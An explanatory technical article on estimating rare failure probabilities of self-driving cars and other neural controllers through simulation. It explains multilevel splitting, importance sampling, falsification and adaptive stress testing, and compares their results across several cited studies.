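# Splitting methods for estimating rare failures of autonomous vehicles and neural controllers

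## Rare failures and the idea of splitting

Multilevel splitting is a method for estimating very small probabilities by simulation. It breaks one rare event into a series of less rare ones, estimates the probability of each from a modest number of simulated trials, and multiplies those probabilities. Engineers use it to estimate how often a self-driving car, an aircraft or a drone would fail when failures are too rare to count directly. The system under test may well contain a trained neural network that nobody can check line by line.

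Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace splitting to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to study the transmission of particles and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to study the shapes of polymer molecules. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it further back, to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, and adds that people largely forgot the idea until the 1990s. Papers on vehicles often call the method subset simulation, a name that comes from structural engineering.

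### A lane change on a simulated motorway

A self-driving car on a simulated motorway comes up behind a lorry and pulls out to overtake. The test evaluates the car's *driving policy*, the whole system that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. The policy drives in *closed-loop simulation*, which means its actions change what it observes next. If it pulls out early, the driver behind brakes, the gap changes, and the next camera image shows the new gap. Recorded camera footage, by contrast, would stay the same whatever the policy did.

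One simulated drive from start to end is a *run*. Testers usually treat the policy as a *black box*, which they can run and observe but whose inner workings they do not use. Sometimes the manufacturer keeps those workings secret, but testers often take this approach even when nothing is secret. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. This includes a large neural network even when the engineers have all its weights.

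Each run is different because the simulator draws the starting positions and speeds, the weather, the other drivers' habits and the sensor noise from a probability model called the *base distribution*. This model is meant to resemble ordinary traffic, where strange events are rare, and any error in it directly affects the final estimate.

Each run then gets a *score*, a single number for how close it came to failure, with lower scores more dangerous. For the lane change a natural score is the smallest time-to-collision during the run: the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both carried on as they were, taken at the worst moment. For two aircraft it might be the distance at their closest approach. A *failure* is a run whose score falls below a fixed threshold, and the *failure probability* is the chance that a run drawn from the base distribution does so. In symbols, with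 X for the random inputs of a run, f(X) for its score and γ for the threshold,

p = P( f(X) < γ ).

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) ran a very similar test in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They put OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, among five other vehicles on about a kilometre of road in the open-source simulator CARLA, and stopped each run after ten seconds at most. They scored each run by its smallest time-to-collision and set the threshold at 0.1 seconds, which catches both crashes and near misses that differ from crashes only by luck. Roughly one run in 10,000 fell below it. The testing algorithm needed only each run's score from the simulator, so a company could submit its software to an outside tester without revealing how the software makes decisions.

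The p in the formula is a probability per run, not yet a rate per mile or per year. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines a similar quantity, the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario, with scenarios drawn from the conditions in which the car is meant to operate.

### Why road miles run out

The obvious alternative to simulation is to test vehicles on the road. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive, using the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

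Suppose first that the cars never kill anyone. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are no worse than human drivers, the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering the same distance without a fatal failure. That distance is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or about 3/F, which is 275 million miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

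That is a lower bound because it assumes the cars have no fatal crashes. If fatal crashes do occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating their rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

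The argument is much weaker for more frequent events. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the simplest claim would require 1.6 million crash-free miles, and estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require 51 million miles. The 2016 fleet sizes are also out of date, but the formulas don't depend on them. Whatever the fleet size, the safer the car, the more miles it takes to show it. Developers also keep changing the software, and miles driven on last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. Norden and colleagues want testing that keeps pace with updates as frequent as daily ones.

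*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that this arithmetic ignores everything about a car except how far it has gone without an accident. Nobody builds a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives, the post argues, so the realistic question is how much the miles add to that confidence. This is a fairer way to weigh the evidence, but it doesn't make road testing sufficient. The post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

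### Why plain Monte Carlo runs out too

Simulated runs cost far less than road miles and injure no one. The simplest way to use them is *plain Monte Carlo*, which draws N independent runs from the base distribution, counts the failures, and divides by N. The estimate is exactly right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

Each run either fails, with probability p, or doesn't, so a single run contributes a variance of p(1 − p). The average of N independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. What matters for a small probability is the error relative to the thing being estimated, since an error of one in a thousand is useless when the truth is one in a million. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error, ε:

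ε = √( (1 − p) / (N p) ).

Turned round, this gives the number of runs needed for a chosen relative error:

N = (1 − p) / (p ε²), or about 1/(p ε²) when p is small.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 million runs of plain Monte Carlo simulation. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and a policy that fails a tenth as often takes ten times as many.

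The formula also means that the expected number of failures, N times p, has to reach about 1/ε² whatever p is. A tester who wants a 10 per cent error needs about a hundred failures and has to simulate until they occur. The 96 deaths in the RAND report fit the same rule, since a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 20 per cent corresponds to a relative error of 10.2 per cent, and 1/0.102² is 96. Simulation makes each failure easier to obtain than road testing does, but it doesn't reduce the number required.

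The time needed to find rare failures by brute force depends on the simulator. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used brute force to collect a trustworthy set of failures at a simulated road junction, with about 800 million runs over three weeks. Each of the four versions of the junction produced between 1,017 and 1,892 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 3 per cent or less. The simulator could complete about 440 runs per second because it was lightweight and a simple car-following model drove the car under test.

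Plain Monte Carlo is less practical for a full driving system that processes rendered camera images. Norden and colleagues used roughly 160,000 plain Monte Carlo runs as their reference for the true answer. At their strictest threshold, one run in 10,000 fails, so the reference contains about sixteen failures and has a relative error of around 25 per cent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that millions of software-in-the-loop tests, which run the vehicle's real software inside the simulation, take a long time even on a high-performance computing cluster. It calls for methods designed for rare events and names importance sampling and splitting.

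*Importance sampling* draws runs from a different distribution, one in which failures are more common, and then reweights the results to correct for the change. Splitting keeps the original distribution. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, calls importance sampling "intrusive" because it changes the distribution, and argues that splitting is easier to apply directly to complex problems. This is useful when testing a black box, because the tester may have little idea which distribution would make failures common.

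### A product of larger probabilities

Splitting starts from an identity in elementary probability. Between ordinary driving and failure, place a series of intermediate score thresholds, or *levels*. Suppose that for the lane change they sit at 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 seconds of time-to-collision, with failure itself as the sixth and last level at 0.1. (These figures are invented for the example.) A run that dips below 0.1 seconds has necessarily dipped below 0.4, and below 0.8, and so on up. The events sit inside one another, and so the probability of the innermost is a product:

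P(f < 0.1) = P(f < 4) × P(f < 2.5 | f < 4) × … × P(f < 0.1 | f < 0.4).

The vertical bar means "given that". With levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = γ and L₀ set at infinity, the general form is

p = ∏ P( f < Lₖ | f < Lₖ₋₁ ), for k from 1 to K.

This factorization is exact, and each factor can be large enough to measure easily. If each of the six factors is 0.1, their product is one in a million.

In the ideal case, we draw 1,000 runs at each level. Of the first 1,000, drawn from the base distribution, 104 might come within 4 seconds of a collision. We then draw 1,000 fresh runs from all possible drives that come within 4 seconds, in their natural proportions, and 97 of these might come within 2.5 seconds. If the counts at the four remaining levels are 92, 110, 101 and 95, the estimate is 0.104 × 0.097 × 0.092 × 0.110 × 0.101 × 0.095, or 0.98 in a million, from 6,000 runs in total.

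The error follows from the plain Monte Carlo formula, applied one level at a time. A probability of 0.1 measured with 1,000 runs has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, which is an error of about 9.5 per cent. When the levels are independent of each other and each error is small, the squared relative errors of the factors very nearly add up in the product:

ε² ≈ 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, so ε ≈ 23 per cent.

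(The exact sum, including the small cross terms, changes the answer from 23.2 to 23.5 per cent.) To match this accuracy, plain Monte Carlo needs N to be about 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or 18.5 million runs, roughly 3,000 times as many as splitting. If the simulator runs in real time and each run lasts ten seconds, one machine would need almost six years for plain Monte Carlo and about 17 hours for splitting. With only 6,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo would nearly always return zero, because the chance of seeing even one failure is about 0.6 per cent.

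The advantage of splitting grows as failures get rarer. For a policy a thousand times safer, with a failure probability of one in a billion, plain Monte Carlo needs 18.5 billion runs to reach the same 23 per cent error. The ideal splitting scheme needs three more levels, for a total of nine, and 1,500 runs at each. That makes 13,500 runs, a little over twice as many as before. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove a general version of this result: in their setting, the computation needed grows like 1/p for plain Monte Carlo, but only like the square of the logarithm of p for splitting.

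For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the levels are spaced so that all the factors are equal (Bréhier; Cérou and Guyader). Using too few levels loses most of the benefit. With the same 6,000 runs, the relative error is about 82 per cent for two steps of one in a thousand each, 39 per cent for three steps of one in a hundred, and 23 per cent for six levels. Going from six levels to twelve barely reduces it further. Testers can't know in advance which times-to-collision will give factors of 0.1, so most let the algorithm set the levels as it goes, from the observed scores.

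### What the ideal case assumes

Nearly all the difficulty lies in drawing 1,000 fresh runs from among those that come within 4 seconds. One correct method is to draw runs from the base distribution and discard those that stay above 4 seconds. This takes about 10,000 draws at the second level, 100,000 at the third, and 100 million at the sixth. Plain Monte Carlo would take less computation.

Practical splitting methods therefore build new runs from those that have already got through. About 100 of the first 1,000 runs survive the first level, and these become the parents of the next 1,000. The children resemble their parents and siblings, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent runs. Bréhier and colleagues, whose analysis assumes independent samples at every level, call the assumption "a severe limitation" in practice and treat their results as the best performance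 the algorithm could reach. Cérou and Guyader show that the squared relative error has a minimum, equal to the sum of the terms in the worked example, and that further terms add to it unless each new sample is independent of its parent.

The 23 per cent is therefore a best case, and how much larger the error is in a real test depends on how well the method reduces the resemblance between runs. Suppose that at each level after the first, 1,000 related runs are worth only 250 independent ones. The relative error then rises from 23 to about 43 per cent. That is a poor estimate by most standards, but plain Monte Carlo with the same 6,000 runs has a relative error of about 1,300 per cent. A bigger problem is that the tester may not know the related runs are worth so few independent ones, and may therefore report an error of 23 per cent.

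The resemblance is harder to remove when a scenario has many random inputs. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, industry practitioners said they already use subset simulation and similar techniques, and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

The ideal case also needs a score that tracks progress towards failure. Time-to-collision works well when the danger is the lorry ahead, because a run that gets within 1.5 seconds of it is a plausible ancestor of one that gets within 0.8 seconds. It works much less well for a car alongside in the next lane. While both vehicles keep their lanes, they are not on a collision course, so the score gives no warning. When the policy starts to pull across, time-to-collision drops almost to zero. If most collisions happen like this, few runs have scores in between, and there is nowhere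 to put the intermediate levels. The last factor might then be 0.001 instead of 0.1, and 1,000 runs at that level would contain one failure on average, giving a relative error of about 100 per cent from that factor alone.

A misleading score also affects later runs, because they descend from earlier ones. The algorithm keeps the runs that got close to the lorry and discards the rest, perhaps including those with a car in the blind spot, which looked harmless. Every later generation then descends from near misses with lorries. The final estimate can be too low, and nothing in the output shows that a whole kind of crash is missing. Norden and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the kinds of failure splitting discovers are limited by the number of samples and by how well the sampler moves between regions of the input space.

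A method can make new runs from the survivors in two ways. *Splitting over scenario settings* treats each run as a full list of inputs fixed in advance, makes small random changes to the list, usually by Markov chain moves that preserve the base distribution, and simulates the changed list from the start. *Trajectory splitting* copies a run at the moment it reaches a level and lets each copy continue from there with fresh randomness.

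## Finding a failure versus estimating how often failures happen

Both kinds of splitting find failures while estimating how often they happen, but many testers want only the failures. An engineer who has just edited the lane-change code wants to see any new crash the edit causes, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the car on public roads needs to know how often it will crash. Corso and colleagues divide black-box testing into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the failure probability. All three tasks use the same simulators and often the same algorithms, so it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

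### Three tasks

Let x be the list of all random inputs in one run, and let b(x) be the probability of x under the base distribution (or its probability density, if the inputs are continuous). As before, f(x) is the score and γ is the failure threshold.

*Falsification* is a search for any input that makes the system fail, whatever its probability:

find x such that f(x) < γ.

Falsification returns one or more failing runs. It needs a range of permitted inputs but no base distribution. Many falsification algorithms minimise the score, so they tend to return the most severe failure they can find.

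*Adaptive stress testing* is a search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to failure:

maximize b(x) subject to f(x) < γ.

A disturbance here is anything random that affects the run at a given time step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a learning algorithm, called the adversary, chooses the disturbance at each step and improves by trial and error. It gains reward for reaching a failure and loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances. If disturbances at different steps are independent, the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its disturbances, so the adversary with the highest total reward causes the most probable failure.

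In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Each step carried a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen disturbance lay from the average one, relative to its usual spread. A collision added no penalty, but a run that ended without one added 10,000 plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The adversary learned to exploit the car's driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

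Which failure is most probable depends on how pedestrians are assumed to behave. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with normally distributed accelerations whose spread they chose. They note that a real pedestrian's behaviour might depend on where the car is or whether the pedestrian is paying attention. The adversary also may not have found the most probable failure, because it learns from a limited number of runs.

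*Estimation of the failure probability* adds up the probability of every failing run:

p = ∫ 1[ f(x) < γ ] b(x) dx,

where the bracket equals 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise. This task makes the heaviest demand on the base distribution. Adaptive stress testing only has to rank failures, so it still works if every probability is wrong by the same factor. An estimate of p would be wrong by that factor.

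| Task | What it returns | Does it need a base distribution? | What a null result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | One or more failing runs | No, only a range of permitted inputs | This search found no failure with this budget |
| Adaptive stress testing | A failing run, ideally the most probable one | Yes, at least to rank failures | The same, so probable failures may still exist |
| Estimation | A probability with an error | Yes, in full | After N failure-free plain Monte Carlo runs, p is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence |

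The bound of 3/N is the RAND rule with runs in place of miles. It holds only for independent runs from the base distribution, because only then is the absence of failures evidence of how common they are. A search that steers its runs toward failures gives no such bound. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at the simulated junction described earlier. When the other car approached from the south, 707 million plain Monte Carlo runs produced 1,028 collisions. A cross-entropy search, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far, took about 32 hours on the same junction, and none of the samples it then generated caused a collision.

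### One likely crash and a thousand unlikely ones

Suppose the simulated motorway has a finite list of scenarios, and the policy fails in two ways. In one scenario, which has a probability of 4 in 10 million, a lorry brakes hard just as the car pulls out, and they collide. The policy also fails in 1,000 scenarios where it overlooks a motorcycle in the car's blind spot. These scenarios differ in the motorcycle's position and speed, and each has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

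If adaptive stress testing works perfectly, it returns the lorry crash, which is 40 times as probable as any other failing scenario. But the blind-spot crashes have a combined probability of 10 in a million, compared with 0.4 in a million for the lorry crash. The total failure probability is 10.4 in a million, and about 96 per cent of failures happen in the blind spot. If the engineers fix only the lorry crash, the failure probability falls to 10.0 in a million.

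Falsification might do better here by luck. An algorithm that finds failing scenarios regardless of their probability would probably return a blind-spot crash, because there are a thousand of them. It would be just as likely to return one if each had a probability of one in a trillion and hardly mattered. Estimation gives the right total probability of failure, and plain Monte Carlo also shows the proportions. Ten million runs would contain about 104 failures, of which about four would involve the lorry.

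The example slightly understates the value of search, because engineers can search again. Once they have fixed the lorry crash, the next search returns a blind-spot scenario. Fixing only that scenario would remove a thousandth of the remaining risk, but a good engineer will see that the fault isn't specific to one motorcycle at one speed, and fixing the general fault removes almost all of the remaining risk.

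With continuous inputs, the most probable failure also depends on how the tester describes the scenario. Suppose the inputs are the car's speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres. Measuring the same gap in seconds multiplies the probability density by the speed, which ranks fast scenarios higher and can change which failure ranks first. The failure probability is the same under both descriptions.

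### When failures are certain to exist

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) ask what it would mean for a driving policy to be correct. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry approaching from behind, whether it acted correctly depends on how much it endangered other people and whether the rules allow exceptions.

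They argue that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the policy does, so no policy can pass a test of never crashing. The test could exclude crashes that were not the car's fault, but this requires a complete set of rules for assigning blame, which they consider subjective and prone to contradiction. They therefore ask how often the car crashes in ordinary traffic rather than whether it can crash. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that in settings such as city driving, "the mere existence of failures is trivial to demonstrate". In their view, the overall frequency of failures and the relative likelihood of different kinds matter more.

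Lee and colleagues make the same observation, using the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, but conclude that testers should look for the most probable failure. Norden and colleagues complain that falsification often returns "exotic adversarial scenarios", which don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

Search is useful because engineers can replay a failing run, find its cause, change the software and check that the same run no longer fails. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Lee and colleagues searched for the most probable near mid-air collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported them to the development team. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor did not. An estimate showing that the new system failed less often overall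 could have hidden such encounters.

Falsification also doesn't need a trusted model of traffic. If the base distribution makes hard braking ten times too rare, an estimate of p may be far too low, but a run that fails in simulation still fails there. It may not fail on a real road, since that also depends on how accurately the simulator models physics and sensors. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) argues that rare-event methods commonly assume simplified probability models, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic. It instead uses an adversarial search that penalizes departures from normal traffic.

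These are good reasons to use search during development. Search is much less useful to a regulator, because ten reproducible crashes could come from a policy that crashes every thousand miles or one that crashes every hundred million. The argument from open traffic is also weaker in a narrow setting. If a car should never hit a stationary wall in good light, one such crash is important evidence, however improbable it is.

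### The share of failures in a search

A search often produces the share of its runs that failed, which looks like a failure rate. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulated a car turning left at a T-junction with four other cars nearby. Under the base distribution, 0.11 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Under their search policy, which favours disturbances that lead to states with a high chance of failure, 22 per cent did. The car was the same in both cases, so the 22 per cent measures how effective the search policy is at causing collisions.

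The formula for importance sampling shows how little the share reveals. If q(x) is the density of the altered distribution, usually called the proposal, the estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1[ f(xᵢ) < γ ], with weights w(x) = b(x)/q(x).

The ideal proposal draws only failing runs, in their natural proportions, so q(x) = b(x)/p for those runs. Every run drawn then fails, whether the policy normally fails once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. The information about how often it fails is entirely in the weights, which all equal p.

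The share can rank situations in the wrong order. In the junction study by Wang and colleagues, collisions under the base distribution were about 520 times as common when the other car came from the north as when it came from the south. Among samples from their trained generators, 21 per cent were collisions when the car came from the south and 0.5 per cent when it came from the north, a factor of 44 in the opposite direction. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless includes the failure rate from an adaptive stress testing search in a combined risk measure for comparing driving policies. That rate may show which policy is easier for a particular adversary to defeat, but it can't be used as a crash rate.

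Weights solve this problem only if the proposal reaches every important kind of failure. If the proposal in the motorway example always produced the lorry crash, every run would have a weight of 0.4 in a million, and so the estimate would also be 0.4 in a million. That is 26 times too low, but the error would not be visible because the estimate would be the same every time. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that black-box methods can badly underestimate a rare-event probability in this way without any diagnostic revealing it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with error guarantees for a finite number of samples.

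### Estimation for a full driving system

Earlier researchers had used importance sampling on simple two-dimensional models of car-following and lane changes. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues set out the estimation task for a complete driving system, including neural networks that process camera images, and treated the system as a black box. They called their approach a risk-based framework.

Their simulator reproduced about 2 kilometres of the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California. The car under test drove among five others, and they scored each run by its smallest time-to-collision. To build the base distribution, they trained neural networks to imitate human drivers in recorded I-80 traffic. For each run, they drew 404 of the network's parameters at random, which slightly varied the style of driving, and also drew random starting positions, angles and speeds.

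They used the cross-entropy method to find a proposal. The algorithm draws a batch of runs, selects the most dangerous 1 per cent, and shifts the proposal towards them, using weights to account for the difference between the proposal and the base distribution. After many rounds it draws a final batch and computes the weighted estimate. The researchers limited how far the proposal could move the driving parameters, partly to keep the other drivers believably human and partly because the weights become numerically unstable with so many inputs. Under the learned proposal, other cars boxed in the car under test, and the cars behind it drove 20 per cent faster.

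The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo, but its advantage in estimating p was less clear. For a policy that relied mainly on lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), with a threshold of 0.14 seconds, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave an estimate of 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of plain Monte Carlo runs gave 20 in a million, with a standard error of 14.1. A reference set of 1.3 million plain runs gave 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. But the algorithm also used 500,000 runs to learn the proposal, so the importance-sampling estimate took 600,000 runs in total. If the reference value is right, 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 in a million, about half that of the importance-sampling estimate.

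The balance was better for the camera-based policy, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. The researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for the estimate. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, they estimated a failure probability of 5.9 in 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 177,000 runs to reach the same standard error at that probability.

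However, at all four thresholds they reported for this policy, the importance-sampling estimate was between 44 and 67 per cent of the plain Monte Carlo estimate. This may be chance, since the errors are large and the same runs contribute to all four comparisons, but a proposal distribution that missed some kinds of crash would produce the same pattern. O'Kelly and Sinha later used splitting in the OpenPilot study with Norden.

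### Methods between search and estimation

A run with 200 time steps and six disturbances at each step has 1,200 random inputs, and a simple proposal over all of them at once is unlikely to fit the failures well. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) builds the proposal one step at a time, using a small neural network that takes the simulation's current state and outputs a distribution for the next step's disturbances. To weight a run, the method divides the density of each step's disturbances under the base distribution by their density under the proposal, then multiplies these ratios over all steps. It needs access to the simulator's state at every step, not just a score at the end of the run.

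They compared it with three other methods on four systems, with ten trials per method and 50,000 runs per trial. The reference values came from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs. The table gives each method's average error as a percentage of the reference probability.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
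| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

The pendulum experiment shows the problem described in the motorway example. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. The method's estimates were 54 per cent too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the computation would not have revealed the error. The state-dependent proposal found both kinds of fall, and its error was 6 per cent. The experiment could not have detected a much smaller error, because the reference contains only about 196 pendulum failures, which makes it uncertain by about 7 per cent. None of the four controllers had to interpret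 camera images, so the results don't show how well the method works on a full driving system.

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* is instead meant to generate many failures in their natural proportions. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise, step by step, into something resembling its training examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) trains one to generate sequences of disturbances. The algorithm simulates a batch of sequences, keeps those with the lowest scores, retrains the model on them and repeats with a stricter threshold. The falling thresholds resemble the levels in splitting, but the algorithm doesn't multiply the probabilities of passing them.

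The hardest of the five tests was a simulated lunar lander that fails if it touches down outside the landing pad. The failure probability was 5.6 in 10 million, and collecting about 1,000 reference failures took 2 billion plain Monte Carlo runs, or 520 days on a single processor core. The other methods each had 100,000 runs for training. Afterwards, 91 per cent of the samples from adaptive stress testing failed, but only 3 per cent of the reference failures had a generated sample close by. For the diffusion model, 67 per cent of samples failed, and 88 per cent of the reference failures had a generated sample close by. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

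Wang and colleagues extended the approach to junctions with varying starting positions and speeds, where coverage ranged from 43 to 90 per cent depending on the other car's direction. Neither diffusion study reports a failure probability from its generator. Estimating one would require the density of each generated sequence to weight it, and the estimate would still be too low if the generator missed some failures.

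### A commercial lorry planner

Most of these experiments used simple driving models from academic research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and Torc Robotics, tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry while random errors distort the lorry's estimate of its position. The size of these errors came from the upper limit in a sensor specification, not from measurements of real sensors.

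The planner had no collisions in 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, which took 26 hours. A standard academic car-following model crashed in 40 per cent of runs. The researchers then trained adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling for 1,000 runs each and evaluated each on 300 more. Collisions occurred in 94.6 per cent of the evaluation runs for adaptive stress testing and about 3 per cent (nine runs) for diffusion-based sampling.

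The diffusion failures were much more probable under the assumed error model, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. The comparison is rough because each total depends on how long the run lasted before the collision. Still, adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most probable failure, and here it evidently didn't. The error patterns suggest one reason. A collision required shifting the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but the adversary first needlessly shifted it to the right.

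To find what 300 failures from adaptive stress testing had in common, the researchers used principal component analysis, which summarizes data by a few patterns that account for most of its variation. They found three clusters. They converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure", and it reproduced the collision in every scenario they tried. An engineer can replay these sequences after each software update. But because a single trained adversary produced all 300 failures, the clusters may reflect that adversary's tendencies as well as the planner's weaknesses.

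Despite the title, Warner and colleagues don't reweight their results to estimate the failure probability. Their only direct evidence of how often failures happen is that 2,000 plain Monte Carlo runs produced no collisions. By the 3/N rule, the failure probability for this scenario and error model is below about 1 in 670, with 95 per cent confidence.

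## Splitting over the settings of a scenario

The Torc lorry planner's 2,000 failure-free runs took 26 hours and showed only that it fails less often than about once in 670 runs. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 the same way would take 30,000 failure-free runs, or about 16 days. Splitting over scenario settings is the simplest way to estimate lower probabilities for such a system, because every run starts from the beginning.

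### A run as a list of numbers

The list of inputs x has to determine everything random about a run before it starts, so simulating the same x twice should give the same score f(x). For the lane change, x might contain the lorry's speed, the gap to the car behind, how hard that car's driver brakes, the rain and the angle of the sun.

The method depends on small changes to the list of settings producing similar runs. This is hard to achieve when noise arises during the run, such as a fresh sensor error at every time step. The tester can add every error to the list, which makes it very long, or generate them all from a single random seed. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, so a small change to the seed can change the run completely.

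The list also needs a base distribution. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) uses splitting to estimate injuries as well as collisions. It uses 15 numbers to describe a cut-in by another vehicle. Twelve are the coefficients of two polynomials, one for that vehicle's movement along the road and one for its movement across it. The other three are the duration of the scenario and the starting speed and lateral position of the car under test. Mixtures of normal distributions, fitted to 12,443 recorded cut-ins, model how the 15 numbers vary together.

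Sharp (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation*, had less data. One of his scenarios was a motorway cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and exposes whatever was in front of it. He used a Bayesian network, a graph showing which inputs depend on which others, and filled the gaps in the data with expert assumptions. He notes that the quality of those assumptions limits the results.

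### One round of the algorithm

Cérou and Guyader treat subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting as two names for the same procedure, which has seven steps:

1. Draw N lists from the base distribution and simulate each one.
2. Sort the runs by score.
3. Set the next level at the score that separates the safest fraction δ of the runs from the rest.
4. Discard that safest fraction, and multiply the running estimate (which starts at 1) by 1 − δ.
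5. Copy survivors at random until there are N runs again.
6. Move each copy to a slightly different list by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, described below, simulating each changed list from the start.
7. Go back to step 2. When the next level would fall below the failure threshold γ, stop and multiply by the share of the current runs that score below γ.

If the algorithm completes J rounds of discarding and m of the N runs in the last population fail, the estimate is

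p̂ = (1 − δ)ᴶ × m/N.

Suppose the smallest times-to-collision in ten lane changes are 9.1, 7.4, 6.8, 5.9, 5.2, 4.4, 3.9, 3.1, 2.6 and 1.8 seconds. With δ = 0.7, the algorithm discards the first seven, sets the level at 3.1 seconds and multiplies the estimate by 0.3. It then makes ten runs from the three survivors. Many of these runs are identical, so step 6 has to make them differ.

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before. Starting from a copy x, the algorithm proposes a nearby list x′ by adding a small random amount to each entry. The proposal must pass two tests. It passes the first with probability min(1, b(x′)/b(x)), where b is the base density, so moves towards less probable settings often fail. It passes the second if its simulated score is at or below the current level. If either test fails, the copy stays at x. The first test needs no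 simulation, so it makes sense to do it first.

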